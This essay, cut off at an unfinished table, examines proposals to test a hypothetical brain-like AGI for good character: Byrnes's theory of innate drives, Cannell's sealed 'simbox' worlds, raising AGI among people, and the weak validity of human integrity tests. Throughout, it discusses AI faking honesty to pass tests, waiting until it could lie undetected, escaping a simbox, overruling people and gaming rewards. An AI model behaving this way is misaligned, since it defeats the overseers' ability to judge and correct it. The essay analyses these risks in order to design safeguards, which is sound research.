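# Screening a brain-like AGI for good character as humans are screened

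## What is a brain-like AGI, and why would anyone screen its character?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI with at least the general ability of a human being. It could learn a trade, run a company or open up a new science without waiting for a person to assign each task. A brain-like AGI would run on computer chips, but it would learn, and come to want things, on the same principles as the human brain. Nobody has built one, but some researchers expect that somebody will. Such a machine might have something like a temperament (a stable disposition to feel and react in certain ways), so people have proposed testing it for good character before anyone gives it power. Employers and intelligence services already screen people this way to keep dangerous candidates out of positions of trust.

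Steven Byrnes, a physicist who taught himself neuroscience to study brain-like AGI, has described in some detail what such a system might look like. His online series on the subject dates from early 2022. He reviewed the whole series in January 2026, and *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* lists his changes.

### A learner and what steers it

In *Two subsystems*, the third post of the series, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, the Learning Subsystem, includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum and makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume. Its outputs are close to random at birth, and it has to learn everything useful that it does later, from language to planning. The smaller part, the Steering Subsystem, consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and evolution has fixed most of its contents. It holds the rules for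 goosebumps and vomiting, and it sends the Learning Subsystem a signal that marks some experiences as good and others as bad.

On this account, that signal explains why people and squirrels turn out so differently. Their cortexes run vaguely similar learning algorithms, but a human brainstem rewards social standing, among other things, while a squirrel's rewards burying nuts in the fall. As a result, they learn different skills and come to want different things.

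Engineers call this arrangement reinforcement learning. A program tries things, code called the reward function scores the results, and the program shifts toward whatever scores well. For the game-playing program AlphaZero, the reward function amounts to plus one for a win. The human equivalent is a long list of innate drives, such as that eating when hungry is good and stubbing a toe is bad, and some of them concern other people. Byrnes thinks the brain uses "model-based" reinforcement learning, in which the learner builds a model of the world, uses it to predict what a plan would lead to, and favors plans whose predicted results look rewarding.

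In *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, an April 2025 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Byrnes said that the source code of a brain-like AGI will have a slot for the reward function, and that the programmers can put whatever they like into it. But they cannot leave it empty. If the reward in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, were always zero, the program would make random moves forever.

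A reward function differs from a list of goals. The hypothalamus contains nothing that corresponds to debt or to a respected colleague. A person's wish to get out of debt grows over years, as innate drives act on a mind that is learning what money is. Byrnes has a theory of how innate drives connect to learned ideas, which Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* explains for general readers. Circuits in the learning part of the brain, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the steering part is about to do. Once trained, they let a learned idea ("a scientist I admire just saw my mistake") trigger a primitive reaction that the person feels as shame. A programmer could therefore know every line of the reward function and still not know what the trained system wants. A test of character is one way to try to find out.

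The neuroscience behind Byrnes's theory has some support but is disputed. The Asterisk essay cites a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That is roughly what one would expect if evolution had put specialized circuitry in the steering part of the brain and left the rest to learning. Other laboratories have traced circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make an isolated animal seek company. But the same essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details", and Byrnes lists opponents, including Steven Pinker and most evolutionary psychologists, who hold that the cortex has a good deal built in. If Byrnes is wrong about the brain, an engineer could still build a learner with a separate reward function, but there would be less reason to hope that copying human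 drives would produce human kindness.

### Choosing the goals or copying the drives

Byrnes sees two broad ways to make such a system safe. In the first, "controlled AGI", the designers decide what the system should try to do and then work to make it try to do that. The goal might be to design a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, or to do whatever a human supervisor asks. Installing the goal is the difficult part. Byrnes lists a drive to do what the supervisor wants among the examples of what a programmer might build in, but adds that no one knows how to implement it.

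On the second route, "social-instinct AGI", the designers work out which innate drives lie behind human compassion and norm-following, remove or weaken the ones they dislike, and install the edited set. The system's goals then grow out of these drives and its experience, as a child's do, rather than being chosen by the designers. The designers' confidence rests on knowing where the motives came from. A developer could also combine the two routes, for instance by giving a task-directed system some social instincts as a safeguard. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes says he is now much more pessimistic about the first route than about social-instinct AGI.

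The *Notes* give some idea of what the copying would involve. Byrnes picks out four forces in human social life:

- Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering.
- Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about oneself, and it grows into a wish for others' good opinion and, later, into pride and a self-image.
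- Schadenfreude Reward is sympathy with the sign flipped, for enemies.
- Provocation Reward is approval with the sign flipped, and leads to picking fights.

Byrnes would leave the last two out. Sympathy alone isn't enough either, because a powerful system that wanted only to maximize human pleasure might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. He counts on approval to counter this with respect for norms and for what other people actually want, though he finds its effects hard to predict and the combined effects of approval and sympathy even harder.

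It is natural to speak of the temperament of an AGI with edited human drives, as Byrnes does, but not of a machine simply given the goal of making a better solar cell. One proposal in the *Notes* is to copy into an AGI an aspect of his own temperament: a strong dislike of being confused and a matching delight in understanding. He believes that in his case it has grown into a stubborn pride in honesty, though he admits that the idea may appeal to him partly because it is familiar, and that in other respects he has "plenty of issues". Temperament in this sense is close to the drives. Character is the set of settled motives and habits that develop from temperament and decide how an agent treats others, above all when it could gain by harming them. A developer who had copied a temperament into an AGI would still want to know what character had developed from it.

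### Why screening looks natural

People have broadly similar drives, but they range from kind to callous. Byrnes says in *Two subsystems* that he has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths very well. They understood science, language and themselves, and could plan and carry out impressive projects. They could correctly say what honor or justice required, but it didn't motivate them. They had some social instincts, since they were more interested in manipulating people than toys, but these were far from typical.

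He tells this story to show that general intelligence does not depend on kindness. It is also a reason not to be too confident in the social-instinct route. If the drives behind kindness can vary so much within one species, a system that engineers model on humans, with an incomplete understanding of those drives, might end up anywhere in the human range or outside it. Byrnes does not know how strong even a single drive, Sympathy Reward, should be. He reasons that if it is weak enough it will do nothing, and if it is strong enough it will overwhelm every other motive, so some strength in between ought to work.

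A developer of brain-like AGI would probably try several settings and several kinds of upbringing, then want to know which of the resulting systems had turned out well. Personnel departments face the same kind of problem, so people turn to the same kind of solution, such as interviews, questionnaires or, more exotically, the sealed simulated worlds that the researcher Jacob Cannell calls simboxes. The choice would matter more than any single hire because the chosen system could run as many copies. Byrnes guesses that when the first brain-like AGI exists, the world will already have enough chips and electricity to run the equivalent of hundreds of millions of them.

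Byrnes himself expects something much worse than a spread across the human range. Unless someone designs the reward function well, he thinks, the AI will be callous and deceptive almost every time. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) gives the argument, where ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. An AI that can found companies or invent scientific fields by itself must have some way of finding actions that work. Byrnes knows of only two that hold up in practice. Either the AI imitates people who are good at such things, or it has goals and searches for whatever actions will achieve them. Brain-like AGI is the second kind, and nothing built into such a search makes it follow the spirit of an instruction. If the objective is that people should be happy, forcibly drugging them becomes a candidate plan, and the rule "it's bad to lie" turns into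 "it's bad to get caught lying".

Humans also pursue outcomes, but most of them are not like this, because evolution also gave them social instincts. Byrnes doubts that programmers will give their machines such instincts unprompted. He expects them to copy the learning part of the brain, add the few drives that any learner needs to get started, such as curiosity, and then add whatever other rewards get results. His example is a reward for raising a bank balance, which would work well until the system could hack the bank. Byrnes writes in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that a major school of thought in AI alignment implicitly assumes that powerful future systems will lack Approval Reward altogether, and so will behave in ways that strike ordinary people as psychopathic.

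This is mostly an argument from how a class of algorithms works. It has some practical support, since people who trained reinforcement-learning agents in the 2010s regularly saw them exploit loopholes in their objectives. But those were narrow systems without anything like a sympathy drive. The large language models behind today's chatbots seem to be evidence against the argument. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes grants that they generally seem nice and says he finds it implausible that the niceness is a front. He thinks they got their abilities mainly by imitating human text and picked up human decency along the way. A commenter on the "ruthless sociopath" post replied that a system that started this way might keep human-like goals even as it learned to pursue outcomes far beyond its training. Byrnes answered that centuries' worth of further learning would dilute the human influence until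 little remained. Neither can point to an actual case to support their prediction. Many researchers also expect language models to reach general intelligence without any brain-like design. If they do, nobody would need to build the kind of machine Byrnes's forecast describes.

If he is even roughly right, though, screening becomes more attractive, because most candidates from a careless process would be dangerous, but also more difficult, because they would have every reason to look safe.

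### Ability, behavior and motive

A test of an AGI might measure its ability (including its knowledge of what people consider right and wrong), its behavior during the test, or the motives that will govern its behavior later, when the test is over and it has something to gain. A developer can judge whether to trust the AGI only from its motives.

Testing an AGI's ability can't replace screening its character, since Byrnes's sociopaths would do perfectly well on an ethics exam. Its behavior is a better guide. Still, an AGI that tells the truth through a month of tests may value honesty, or may only be afraid of getting caught. Both motives produce the same conduct during the tests, but they lead to different conduct when a lie would benefit the AGI and no one could detect it. Byrnes remarks in the *Notes* that an AGI that was only afraid of getting caught would simply wait until it had a really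 good plan.

Byrnes tests the distinction on himself there, in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist worries that a superhuman system could find lies it could hardly imagine being caught in, and that nothing would then hold it back. The optimist notes that Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even by people who wouldn't much mind, yet happily contradicts someone in public, knowing it will annoy them, as long as he is confident that he's right. That pattern fits pride in being honest rather than fear of disapproval. Byrnes tentatively concludes that such sturdier motives exist but arise only under certain conditions.

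A good test of character would have to use the optimist's method, which is to find situations in which the two motives predict different conduct and see which conduct appears. The method works for Byrnes because he is examining himself and wants to know the answer. But a candidate that understood the test's purpose could work out what an honest agent would do in each situation and do that. Training may even favor such a candidate. Byrnes suspects that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because other people react immediately to how one comes across.

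Asking an AGI about its motives doesn't help much either. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Byrnes imagined an AGI that falsely assures its makers it has humanity's best interests at heart. He still thinks developers should "absolutely" test such systems in sealed environments, but he warns that they can learn only so much that way. The case for screening therefore depends on whether any test can reveal the motives of a candidate that knows what the testers hope to see.

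## What tests of character have been proposed for a brain-like AGI?

The most detailed proposal is *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) by Jacob Cannell, who was running a startup and writing about brain-inspired AI in his free time. AI agents would grow up, compete and cooperate in sealed simulated worlds, or simboxes (short for simulation sandboxes), while people outside watched how they treated one another. The agents wouldn't know that anyone was testing them, so they couldn't tailor their behavior to what the testers hoped to see.

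Cannell wants researchers to agree on a benchmark for altruism and compete to beat it, which is how AI research has usually advanced on abilities such as recognizing images or playing a game. He wants this testing done in simulation. Carmakers already test in simulation, and simulations have replaced test explosions of nuclear weapons. He argues that an AGI is probably far more dangerous than a car or a nuclear weapon, so it should also be tested in simulation before anyone tries it in the real world.

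### Scoring altruism from outside

Cannell's proposed agents start out selfish, with a drive for what he calls empowerment, roughly the ability to steer the future and keep one's options open. He thinks that no general learner can get far without this drive, but that an agent with no other drive would be dangerous. As the agent grows up among others, it learns to predict what they want, much as a child does. The design then has to connect those predictions to the agent's own goals, so that concern for others gradually takes over from the drive for empowerment. The timing matters because an agent that changes too early may never learn enough to understand anyone, and one that changes too late may already be powerful and selfish. A simbox is meant to show whether a given design produces this change at the right time.

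The simplest version could be a text adventure in which a language model describes the world and the agents type what they do and say. Later versions might resemble the building game Minecraft, and the most elaborate would be whole fantasy worlds. The designers would arrange these worlds so that agents' interests repeatedly conflict with those of others. In a famine, say, one agent might hold the only grain. Its decision has to affect the others enough that they would have strong opinions about it.

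Cannell uses "alignment" to mean the degree to which one agent pushes the world in the direction that others would push it if they could. He leaves out the formal definition but compares it to a weighted sum of dot products between the agents' preferences. Suppose the grain holder can share or hoard, and a neighbor rates sharing at +2 and hoarding at −2. An agent that rates them at +3 and −1 scores (3 × 2) + (−1 × −2) = 8 with that neighbor. A selfish agent that rates them at −1 and +3 scores (−1 × 2) + (3 × −2) = −8, and an indifferent agent scores zero. The full measure would add up such products over many agents and outcomes, weighted by how much each agent counts and how far off each outcome is.

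Nobody can determine an agent's preferences this neatly, so randomly chosen panels of human judges would watch what the agents did in these situations and rate it. Developers would put the ratings on a common scale and train narrow AI programs to predict a panel's ratings, so that the programs could score far more lives than people have time to watch. The judges would see what an agent did when its neighbors weren't looking, and Cannell expects them to be able to search its thoughts as well.

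The ratings never go back into the simulation. An agent that received them as rewards would learn to please the judges, which it could do by appearing kind without being kind. In a simbox, the agent doesn't know that judges exist, so it can't perform for them. It can still behave well to impress its neighbors, who will reward a good reputation as human neighbors do, so its conduct in private is especially informative.

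Cannell expects altruism scores to fluctuate while the agents are growing up. He points out that even the most altruistic adults may have been selfish as children, and nobody judges them for it. Developers would therefore need many evaluations, at different ages and levels of ability. He hopes they could use the results to work out how altruism changes as a design becomes more capable, and to predict how it will change beyond the range they have tested.

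Unlike a hiring process, a simbox mainly tests designs, meaning an architecture and a way of training it, rather than individuals. Most agents would spend their whole lives in the simbox, and little except their scores would ever leave it. Once a design had done well enough, the developers would normally train a fresh agent in the real world, which Cannell counts as one extra training run. They would then be trusting an agent that had never taken the test, much as an employer might trust an applicant because the applicant's identical twin, raised in another country, turned out to be kind.

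### The winner's choice

Small acts of generosity don't show what an agent would do with great power. Cannell proposes a final trial for the most promising designs, in which one agent has beaten all the others and finds a last piece of powerful magic. The agent can use it to bring the others back to life and give them lasting power, but will die if it does. Or it can leave the others dead and rule the world permanently. Cannell picked this choice because it resembles one he thinks a real AGI might face, between making a great sacrifice to give people power and putting its own survival first.

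An agent that gave up its life here would provide about as strong evidence of altruism as conduct can, as long as it understood and believed the offer. A refusal is harder to interpret, because plenty of decent people would hesitate to die for strangers. Taking power in the first place also proves little about the agent's character, since a good agent might do so to stop a bad one. Cannell says he aims to match the most altruistic humans, so he may not mind rejecting agents that are only as good as ordinary people.

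The other agents can do some of the judging too. Cannell would run several worlds in parallel, each with its own winner. At the last moment, the developers would copy out the losers, including any that had died, show them in full how the different worlds had turned out, and give them time to choose which one to live in. A winner would score well if its world attracted the others.

He compares this to the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a rule from economics that, in an auction, charges each bidder for the harm its presence does to the others. The winner's score is its externality, meaning everyone else's total welfare with its decision minus what that total would have been without it. If the others' welfare would have added up to 100 without the decision and comes to 140 with it, the winner scores +40.

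This method lets the agents who would have to live under the winner decide what a good life is in their fantasy world, so nobody outside has to decide for them. But they can judge only what has happened by the time they decide. They couldn't tell a ruler who would become a tyrant a century later from one who wouldn't, unless the simulation ran for another century.

### A world without a judgment day

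All this depends on the agents not believing that their lives are a test. Cannell is more worried about religion than about the agents discovering the truth. He isn't much worried about discovery because they would grow up without computers or the idea of a simulation, and with senses fitted to the physics of their own world. He says that Einstein, if raised in a village around 400 BCE, might at best have become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and more likely a farmer.

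An agent that expects a reward in the afterlife has a selfish reason to behave well, so the observers could no longer tell whether it fed the hungry because it cared about them or because it hoped for heaven. Belief in an imaginary judge makes the evidence as unreliable as belief in the real observers does, because either belief gives a callous agent a reason to act kindly.

Developers could find out by looking into the agent's thoughts, but Cannell expects that doing this for every important decision would take too many resources. He would rather design the agents' beliefs. Ideally, their cultures would not believe in cosmic judgment. Failing that, their gods should judge by rules that have nothing to do with kindness. His example is the Aztec afterlife, in which warriors who died in battle accompanied the sun, and people killed by lightning or drowning went to a special paradise. Someone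 with those beliefs has no reason to share grain for the sake of the afterlife.

Keeping the agents from believing in judging gods may be hard, because human societies have repeatedly come to believe in them. Cannell finds some encouragement in Greek philosophy and in Confucianism, which takes little interest in the afterlife. But he admits that atheism is uncommon, came late in history and may need the support of science, which a low-technology world lacks. The designers could write a suitable religion for the first generation, but they couldn't be sure that clever agents would leave it unchanged.

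The rule is also harder to apply to agents with the social drives that Byrnes wants to copy. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he observes that people sometimes care how they would look to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character, even when they expect no reward. Such an imagined onlooker may be part of a person's conscience, and an agent might be good because it had one. Cannell's observers would have to distinguish an agent that hopes to gain from its god's approval from one that would simply be ashamed to be cruel.

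### Checking a theory or tinkering until something passes

Byrnes replied to the proposal in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), which includes Cannell's answers. Byrnes thinks simbox testing is an excellent idea. He wants people to start work now on the secure software, on making such tests a habit among developers, and on deciding exactly which tests to run. But he would treat the simbox as an extra layer of protection, on top of other reasons to expect the system to be safe.

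Byrnes approves of using the simbox to check a theory of why the system should turn out well. He distrusts using it without such a theory, where developers simply try a design, see how it scores, and keep adjusting it until something passes.

In practice he sees a continuous scale. At the theoretical end he puts Vanessa Kosoy's work toward a mathematical proof of AGI safety, which he doubts will succeed. At the opposite end, developers make a system as capable as they can and see what comes out. Alex Turner's scheme falls somewhere in the middle. In it, the trainers guess what a young AGI is thinking about in different situations and time the rewards to encourage the right motives. The guesses may well be wrong, but they give the developers some idea of where the scheme could fail and what to test.

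Tinkering is risky because very different motives can produce the same conduct. Byrnes says elsewhere in the same post that a thousand different reward functions could give brain-like learners a thousand wildly different sets of desires, yet the learners might all act alike for a while. Money, allies and a good reputation are useful for almost any goal. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. Even though the agents never see their scores, developers who throw out every design that scores badly and adjust the rest are selecting for whatever earns a high score, so a flaw that never shows up in the simbox will survive every round.

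A theory of how character develops lets researchers test more than whether agents behave well. Suppose they believe that an agent will take pride in honesty only if it has a strong dislike of being confused. They can raise some agents with that drive and some without it, and look for the difference the theory predicts. If they don't find it, they have learned that the theory is wrong, even if all the agents behaved well.

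Cannell answered that a theory would be ideal, but that developers mostly have to settle for tinkering. He says deep learning progressed that way, with much of the theory coming afterward. That history is fair, but developers of an image classifier could see its mistakes and try again. AGI developers may not get another try if an AGI's flaws appear only after it has gained real power. Byrnes replied that Cannell was underestimating himself. He thinks Cannell has fairly specific ideas about how altruism should develop and how it could go wrong, and that these already guide the choice of tests.

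They also disagree about how many separate innate reactions make up human social instincts. Byrnes suspects that Cannell expects about five, while Byrnes himself expects about thirty, though he offers both numbers loosely. The difference matters a great deal for trial and error. If each reaction could only be on or off, five would allow 32 combinations (2⁵) and thirty would allow more than a billion (2³⁰). Developers wouldn't have to try them all, but they would need some theory to decide which ones to skip.

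### Ignorance or realism

The agents' ignorance keeps them contained and prevents them from faking good behavior to pass the test, but it also makes the test conditions differ from those of real use. Byrnes regards this difference, which engineers call distribution shift, as the main problem with relying on simboxes, since behavior may change along with the conditions. Agents that have never heard of computers can't plan an escape from one, but an AGI working in the real world will know that it runs on a computer and that people can copy or edit it. The same training procedure could produce kind agents in the simbox and unkind ones outside.

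Developers could close the gap by teaching the agents about computers, but then the agents might work out where they were. A model trained on internet text, as today's language models are, has already learned too much for this kind of test.

Cannell replies, in a response Byrnes prints, that the great differences between the worlds of people born in 0 AD and 2000 AD seem to have made little difference to human alignment. He argues that any mechanism worth using in an AGI should be at least as robust, and adds that designers can include analogs of technological ideas if necessary. Magic has this role in the simbox proposal. The agents would have to work out its rules as they would those of physics, which would also let developers measure the agents' inventiveness. Some spells could stand in for nuclear weapons, and resurrection for uploading a mind to a computer.

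The comparison with history gives only partial support. Human sympathy has probably not changed much in two thousand years, and it survived the arrival of science and electricity, but how people acted on it changed a good deal. A Roman could be kind to friends and family and still own slaves without guilt. Nobody, then or now, has had to decide whether to rewrite their own motives or has had millions of copies of themselves to work with.

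Magic would narrow the gap in some cases. A doomsday spell could show whether an agent would use a doomsday weapon, and a spell that duplicates its caster could show how an agent gets along with its copies. But each such spell gives a clever agent another idea it could use to work out what kind of world it lives in.

Byrnes thinks the gap matters less when the developers have a good theory, because they know which failures to look for and can build worlds that would provoke those failures. He doesn't think anyone knows enough yet. The step from having no concept of computation to having one seems to him dangerous, hard to reason about in advance, and risky to test even in a simbox.

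The simulated society may also differ from the real one because computing power limits how many distinct agents it can hold. Cannell estimates that a cluster of 1,000 high-end graphics chips could run 100 to 1,000 agents at human speed or faster, but only if the agents share most of their skills, concepts and memories. He warns that too much sharing would produce a hive mind. To limit this, he would spread similar agents over many worlds and fill each world with simulated extras. A society the size of a village might be enough to expose an agent that cheats or bullies its neighbors, but it would show much less about how the agent would treat foreigners or a species it had no use for.

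A harsh world also raises the question of what developers owe the agents in it. Cannell suggests avoiding or faking pain where possible, and storing every agent that matters morally so that someone can revive it later. He reckons the electricity to run a human-like mind might eventually cost about $10 a year. For now, though, he gives priority to the danger from AGI. Removing pain would make the test less informative, because observers could not see how an agent behaves after someone hurts it.

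### Raising the system among people

A developer could raise the system in the real world instead of an artificial one. Jilk, Herd, Read and colleagues (2017) defended a version of this idea in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, five years before Cannell's essay. They call brain-like AGI "neuromorphic" and argue that people can sensibly reason about such a system by comparing it to a human being, which would be a mistake with most other machines.

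Jilk and his colleagues would begin by installing basic social drives, such as the drives to care for others, to belong and to cooperate. These would work before the system had any language or concepts, as hunger does in a baby. They think the system may need such drives to become intelligent at all, as well as to be friendly. They would also make rewards wear off, as food loses its appeal after a meal. This is supposed to prevent a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that turns the whole world into paperclips because it can never have enough of them.

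The upbringing, with plenty of friendly human contact and good moral examples, comes only after the learner has social drives. Without those drives, a loving family would have nothing to develop, just as raising a chimpanzee lovingly in a human home does not make it human.

In *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, an essay for a prize competition, Jilk later gave a simpler reason for the approach. He thinks nobody will ever be able to prove that an AGI is safe, and that developers should therefore choose the kind of mind they have the most experience with, since people have been bringing up children for thousands of years. He calls this a "devil you know" strategy. He also accepts that nobody can know what goals such an AGI would have as an adult, just as parents can't know this about their children. Developers can at most hope that one of its lasting goals will be to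 preserve humanity.

One reader commented on Jilk's essay that even small errors would sharply reduce safety. Engineers might come very close to a human mind and still get one that was severely deluded and produced delusions millions of times faster than a person could. A laboratory can dismiss a human researcher who loses touch with reality, and a team can stop a member from seizing power, but doing either with a superhuman machine would be much harder. The developers would therefore need to build a mind within the sane and ethical part of the human range, and Jilk's essay doesn't describe how they could check that they had.

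Byrnes also commented, and partly agreed with Jilk. He wrote that the next step should be his own project of working out human social instincts. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) outlines his plan for neuroscientists who don't follow the AI safety literature. In his view, the learning part of an adult brain is far too complex to understand directly, so researchers should study the innate drives instead. Screening an AGI this way would mean examining its reward function and upbringing before interviewing it.

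More recently, *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) has taken the comparison with parenthood further. Developers would start with firm control over the system and relax it gradually, as good parents do. They would negotiate the system's goals with it, and discuss a planned update or shutdown with it instead of just announcing one. The essay rejects permissive parenting because a "child machine" (Alan Turing's phrase) could do a great deal of damage if it got control of safety-critical systems. At each step, somebody would still have to judge whether the system was ready for the next. The system would know that its freedom depended on that judgment, so it could be tempted to fake good character, a temptation that agents in a simbox don't face.

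### Altruism or honesty

Testers also need to decide what kind of character they want. Cannell looks for altruism, which he defines as promoting other agents' values or, as an approximation, their empowerment. Power and options are useful for almost any purpose, so an AGI that gave people more of both wouldn't need to know exactly what they wanted.

Byrnes objects that an AGI that always wanted people to have more options later would never want them to use any up. It might even try to change people until they wanted nothing except power, and gave up friendship and fun. Cannell suggests giving the goal a date. An AGI that wants people to be as powerful as possible in 2048 won't care what they do with their power in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this would remove this particular problem. But a simbox might easily fail to reveal the problem, because an agent that accumulated resources for its neighbors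 would look generous until they asked to spend them.

By 2026 Byrnes favored a rather different character, described in the *Notes* as a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". He says he hates this plan too, but expects the others to be worse. The AGI would have read-only access to books and websites. It would try to work out what people should do about the arrival of superintelligence and tell them what it found. Byrnes hopes it would leave the decisions to them.

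He wants the AGI to be disagreeable because one that wants people's approval right away will flatter them, and one that wants their approval in the end may brainwash them. Pride in being helpful isn't enough either. Most people don't think it's especially kind or helpful to refuse to drop an argument, so an AGI that had absorbed the usual idea of helpfulness would learn to let people stay wrong.

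An altruism score could therefore reward the wrong thing. If an agent kept telling a hungry village that its harvest plan wouldn't work, some of Cannell's judges might mark it down as tactless or unkind. A tester who shared Byrnes's aims would approve, as long as the agent had good grounds for saying so. Such a tester would look for occasions when the truth was unwelcome and a pleasant lie would have been safe.

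The source of the AGI's honesty would also matter. Byrnes gives the example of Bob, who is proud of his knowledge of wine. Bob may have taken up wine because people he admires think highly of it, or he may just love drinking it and admire other wine lovers as a result. Byrnes would rather have an AGI come to honesty in the second way, through its own delight in understanding things. An AGI that valued honesty mainly because the people it admired did might settle for seeming honest. Testers could try to tell the two kinds of AGI apart by placing the agent among others who don't care about accuracy and seeing whether it still does.

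A programmer could probably carry out Byrnes's plan to leave out the spiteful drives easily, by permanently fixing the AGI's friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". Byrnes isn't worried that this would make the AGI a pushover, since it could still fight bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But he thinks people understand one another partly by briefly simulating each other's feelings, and an AGI that had never felt spite might be worse at this. It may therefore need a little spite, perhaps only during training, and a test that allowed none might reject the version that understood people best.

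Even an honest AGI without spite could be dangerous. Byrnes says that an AGI that cares too little about the future won't concentrate on what matters, while one that cares too much will try to escape and act on its own judgment. Cannell's final trial wouldn't necessarily catch this, because an agent willing to die for everyone else might also be willing to overrule them for their own good.

Byrnes has no test for the character he describes. He lists "test protocols" among the things missing from his plan, which he says is a very long way from where it should be. He intends to study human personality next. He believes that people differ in temperament largely because their innate drives differ in strength, and he wants to find out which strengths produce adults who care about the truth and which produce adults who tell others what they want to hear. If he succeeds, developers will have a theory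 to check in a simbox. The project relies on a large body of psychological research on personality, so the quality of psychologists' measurements will limit its results.

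## How well do psychological tests predict misconduct at work?

Psychologists measure personality mostly by asking people about themselves. For decades, employers have used such questions to screen out applicants who might steal, cheat or turn violent, and researchers have compared the scores with what people later did. The scores predict misconduct only weakly, and the evidence is poorest for misconduct that people try to hide.

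### What applicants have to answer

Integrity tests are questionnaires for predicting theft and other misconduct at work. Paul Sackett, an organizational psychologist, describes three kinds in *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection*. Overt tests came out of the polygraph industry in the 1960s and 1970s, and their purpose is obvious to applicants. Applicants say how common they think theft is, how easy it would be, how harshly employers should punish it and whether they have thought about doing it. A typical question might be whether a good worker who takes home a few dollars' worth of stock should be fired. Some overt tests also include questions about thefts the applicant has committed.

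The purpose of personality-based tests is less obvious. Applicants respond to statements about dependability, thrill-seeking, hostility or trouble with authority, such as "I get bored unless I'm taking risks", and the employer uses the answers to estimate how likely each applicant is to break rules.

Conditional reasoning tests look like logic puzzles. In Sackett's example, applicants have to explain why American cars have become more reliable. One answer is that carmakers used to know less about building reliable cars. Another is that they built bad cars on purpose to sell more spare parts. The theory is that people inclined to misconduct tend to see bad motives in others, so they find the spare-parts answer more convincing.

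Employers also use general personality inventories, which usually measure five broad traits: extraversion, emotional stability, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. A conscientiousness item might be "I finish what I start."

Psychologists developed the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) to help diagnose mental disorders. It has several hundred true-or-false statements about things like sleep, mood, family quarrels, strange experiences and trouble with the law. Police departments and nuclear power plants use inventories like it to exclude candidates who seem unstable or reckless.

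In a structured interview, the interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and mark the answers on a fixed scale. They might ask about a time when the candidate followed a rule to their own disadvantage. In an unstructured interview, they ask whatever comes to mind and form an impression.

### A correlation of 0.3 among 1,000 applicants

The usual measure of how well a test works is its validity coefficient, the correlation between people's scores and a later outcome, such as disciplinary action. The coefficient is 0 if the scores don't help predict the outcome and 1 if they predict it perfectly. Sackett puts the average coefficient for integrity tests as predictors of misconduct between 0.2 and 0.3.

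Suppose that 1,000 people apply for 800 jobs and that 100 of them would commit misconduct if hired. An employer who chose at random would reject about 20 of the 100. An employer who rejected the 200 applicants with the worst scores on a test with a validity of 0.3 would reject about 37 of the 100, along with about 163 people who would have behaved well. (This assumes that scores and the tendency to misconduct both follow a bell curve.) The other 63 would be hired and make up about 8 percent of the workforce, compared with 10 percent under random selection.

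For a supermarket chain, this is a modest improvement with little downside. The chain has to turn away 200 people anyway, and drawing lots would have excluded about 180 harmless ones. Sackett explains that the case for the tests depends on whether a workforce chosen with them misbehaves less, on the whole, than one chosen without them. But a developer who picks a single AGI to copy can't rely on such an average, because if that AGI were one of the 63, every copy would start out with the same flaw.

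Misconduct depends on the situation as well as the person. In his slides, Sackett asks about taking $20 from a friend's wallet, taking it from a cash drawer, and keeping it when a salesclerk gives too much change. Many people who would never rob a friend might keep the change. He points out that circumstances can raise or lower the share of people who misbehave, while differences in character help determine who does so in a given situation. A test score that predicts who will steal from a cash drawer is therefore only indirect evidence of what the same person would do with far more power.

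### The dispute over integrity tests

The best-known estimates come from *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992), a technical report for a US defense research center. A journal published it in 1993 as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*. The report pooled 665 correlations from many studies, covering 576,464 data points. The average correlation with misconduct was 0.47, which is high for a personality measure.

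That average combines very different kinds of evidence. When the researchers counted only misconduct that people admitted, the correlation was 0.58. When they used outside evidence, such as company records and supervisors' ratings, it was 0.32. Among current employees who took overt tests, the correlation with their own admissions reached 0.99. A correlation that high suggests that the test and the admissions measured almost the same thing, perhaps how much people were willing to admit.

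The figures most relevant to hiring come from studies that tested applicants and later checked outside evidence about them. For misconduct in general, Ones and colleagues put the validity of overt tests at 0.39 and of personality-based tests at 0.29. Overt tests were originally supposed to predict theft, but their validity for detected theft alone was only 0.13. Ones and colleagues thought this figure might be too low because theft records are so unreliable, but calculated that even a generous correction would raise it only to 0.20.

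Researchers concluded that the tests mainly measure conscientiousness rather than a specific tendency to steal. Conscientious employees come to work on time, follow the rules and don't turn up drunk, so the tests are useful to a store manager. They are much less useful for detecting someone patiently planning a large fraud, who may also be punctual and careful.

Twenty years later, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, with stricter rules about which studies to include. Across 104 studies, they found an overall correlation of 0.32 between integrity test scores and misconduct. The result again depended on the source of the misconduct data. The correlation was 0.42 for self-reports, but 0.15 for employee records and 0.11 for reports by other people.

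The table applies these estimates to the 1,000 applicants above, assuming for comparison that the base rate is always 10 percent and the employer always turns away the 200 people with the worst scores.

| Test and outcome | Source | Validity | Wrongdoers turned away, out of 100 |
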